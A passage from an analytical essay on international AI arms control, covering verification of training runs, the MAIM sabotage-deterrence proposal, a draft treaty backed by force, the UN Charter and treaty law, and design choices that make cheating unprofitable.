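In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often identical and use the same facilities, so inspectors would need extensive access to a state's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. This could make military deployments easier to monitor, but it would not stop a state from secretly training a more capable model.

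Training may be easier to monitor than AI in general. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A large run is fairly visible because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of power and good cooling. But the same data centre may do commercial, intelligence and military work, and an inspector who checks the size of a run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

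Better technology may not help, because an AI system that detects forbidden runs more reliably can also extract more secrets from the same records, including records that a rival stored years earlier. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state restricts the data it provides, its rival becomes less certain of compliance, and the rival's politicians demand still more access.

A dispute over inspections can come down to small numbers. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a finding from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

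For AI, Daley recommends what he calls "filterability", meaning that monitoring equipment should report whether a state has complied and as little else as possible. The inspected state should be able to check this. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but it is unknown whether the method would withstand a determined government.

A ceiling on training would also become outdated as methods improved. More efficient training could produce a dangerous model below the ceiling, and a model can gain abilities by using more computing power after training. The sides would have to revise the agreement regularly, which would give them new chances to argue about what monitoring is adequate.

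### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way for threats to work even without an agreement. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres. Most of this sabotage would be preventive rather than preemptive, since no attack would be imminent, although *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls it preemption.

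Under the proposal, rivals would also discuss what would provoke sabotage, follow a known sequence of increasingly severe responses, and adopt measures that let each side see the other's work. States would avoid hardening their AI facilities in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. Under MAIM, states would sabotage a dangerous project before it was finished, rather than retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

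Within days, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubting that the threat would deter anyone. A state that halts its programme out of fear gives up the same thing it would lose in an attack. In the opening example, if the cheater would lose only the money it had spent, worth 1 instead of 7, the chance of an attack in time would have to be 75 per cent to deter cheating.

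Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if a state goes ahead with its project. The state would have to spend resources on protection, which slows its research, and it might choose less alarming methods. Continuing despite several warnings would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are much smaller when the project is secret, because a rival cannot send warnings about a programme it has not found.

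Without a clear threshold for attack, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* cites the RAND critics' warning that this could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a threshold, which is fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems build their successors. They also think a threat can be somewhat vague and still work. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

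That comparison is weak evidence. Rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, and everyone would notice a blackout, whereas outsiders might not notice that a laboratory had automated its research. The critic David Abecassis adds that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this transition taking months to years, and that better monitoring would allow an earlier threshold.

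AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that MAIM depends on states seeing each other's progress, which is harder than its supporters admit. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that states will accept monitoring only if they have a strong reason to. This is a fair case for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race. But Debs and Monteiro's model implies that adding a stronger threat before the monitoring is good enough could lead to attacks on states that had done nothing.

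The RAND critics think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was hit might also be able to block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is very vulnerable to attack, because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the chip supply depends on a few bottlenecks. An attacker might need to damage only some of these. But an attacker can't exploit these weaknesses in a hidden programme until somebody finds it.

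Wildeford is sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he, Delaney and Abecassis also question whether governments would have the foresight to act against a rival that was racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. Plans would therefore probably exist, but leaders would still have to order an attack on a nuclear power, and in 1964 American leaders decided against attacking even China's unfinished nuclear programme. A rehearsal like the one Stokes recommends might make the threat more believable, but it might also convince the rival that an attack was coming anyway.

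### A treaty backed by force

Others would attach the threat to an agreement. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that if a country outside it broke the limits, the moratorium's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that anyone making such a threat must assume that there is a level of progress other states can recognise and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

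Four MIRI researchers have since drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

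States would look for hidden chips using supply records, power use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. If they found a violation, they could apply sanctions and other ordinary pressure. Article 12 of the draft also provides for "Protective Actions" to disrupt a dangerous programme, with military force as a last resort and a review afterwards.

This design makes early discovery more likely, because a secret programme would have to start hiding once it had a few dozen chips, long before it could match a modern data centre. The low limits also reflect the proposal's aim of preventing human extinction by AI that nobody can control. A state that shares this fear would see an attack as protection for everyone, including the cheater's own people, and might be more willing to carry it out.

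The threat is fairly believable against a small country, but much less so between the two leading members, the United States and China, because one would have to bomb the other to enforce the treaty. Reviewing the attack afterwards would do little to prevent escalation, which might begin within hours. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about a similar agreement and assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations unless states can switch off each other's AI infrastructure.

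### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to peace. Training a model in breach of an agreement is not an armed attack by any ordinary reading, and the United States and China can both veto action by the Council. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be, so announcing a preventive attack in advance does not make it legal.

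A treaty could try to solve this by having each member consent to protective attacks on its own territory. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can give such consent in advance, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter duties override any conflicting treaty. A government that had signed such a clause would also probably withdraw its consent once missiles were launched.

Matching a violation is easier to justify legally than attacking the violator. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with more members, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the cheater. The state that discovered the cheating could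 then lawfully resume the forbidden work, but Article 60 gives it no right to bomb the cheater's data centres.

The procedure could still delay the finder's response. The convention normally requires three months' notice before a party acts on a breach, except in cases of special urgency. If the cheater's capability doubled every six months, it would grow by another 41 per cent while the finder waited. An AI agreement could avoid this delay by allowing the injured state to respond immediately to a confirmed breach.

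### Keeping the dilemma from arising

In the opening example, the threat fails because the finder has a 25 per cent chance of discovering the programme in time but needs at least 30 per cent. The two states can change both figures before they sign.

Earlier detection is the most direct improvement. Suppose monitors have a 25 per cent chance of detecting a programme that takes a year, or about 2.4 per cent each month. If the programme took two years, the same monitors would have a 44 per cent chance of finding it. A lower ceiling on chips or training can therefore help even if monitoring gets no better, because the cheater needs more time to make dangerous gains. Daley also wants equipment that reports on training as it happens, and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. He writes that discovering a forbidden run after the cheater has trained and copied the model provides "information,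 not a warning".

Reserve capacity reduces what a state can gain by cheating. In 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly ended an informal moratorium with a large series of nuclear tests. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks but took until the following April to resume atmospheric testing. When it accepted the partial test ban in 1963, the US government therefore promised its military that it would keep its laboratories working and stay ready to test again.

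A state that limits AI could similarly keep trained staff, electricity supplies and idle chips. If these let it catch up soon after another state cheated, the gain from cheating might fall from 3 to 1, and a 12.5 per cent chance of attack would be enough to deter cheating. The finder might not even need to threaten an attack. With a gain of 1 and a 25 per cent chance of discovery, a penalty of 3 is enough. Sanctions or the loss of chips held in escrow might impose a penalty of that size.

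Idle chips would also help a state that wanted to cheat. If they cut the time needed for a secret programme from two years to one, the chance of discovery would drop from 44 per cent back to 25 per cent. The two states could reduce this risk by each storing its idle chips under seals that the other monitors. Either could still break the seals to respond to a breach of the agreement, but not secretly.

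Remedies also work better if states agree on them before anyone has cheated, when no state knows whether it will be the one that needs them. Daley suggests defining a significant breach in advance and attaching graduated consequences to it, such as stricter inspections or suspended access to markets. The agreement could also guarantee the injured state a period to catch up. Finke describes a kind of kill switch that states would set up in advance. Members would jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop work by withholding its key.

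Automatic penalties give states a reason to make false accusations, especially a state that wants an excuse to resume forbidden work. If the agreement had an independent body to receive secret evidence, that body could also confirm a breach before the heaviest penalties applied, while lighter measures began immediately. The body would need to decide within days or weeks, because a long inquiry would give the cheater the time that early detection was meant to deny it.

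An agreement can also make cheating less attractive by letting a dissatisfied state leave openly. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal for extraordinary events with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. That is shorter than most treaties require, but long enough for the other members to prepare. In the opening example, secret cheating is worth 0.5 when the chance of discovery is 25 per cent and discovery is certain to lead to an attack. If leaving openly were worth 0.6, the dissatisfied state would give notice instead, and its rival could start racing from the same level.
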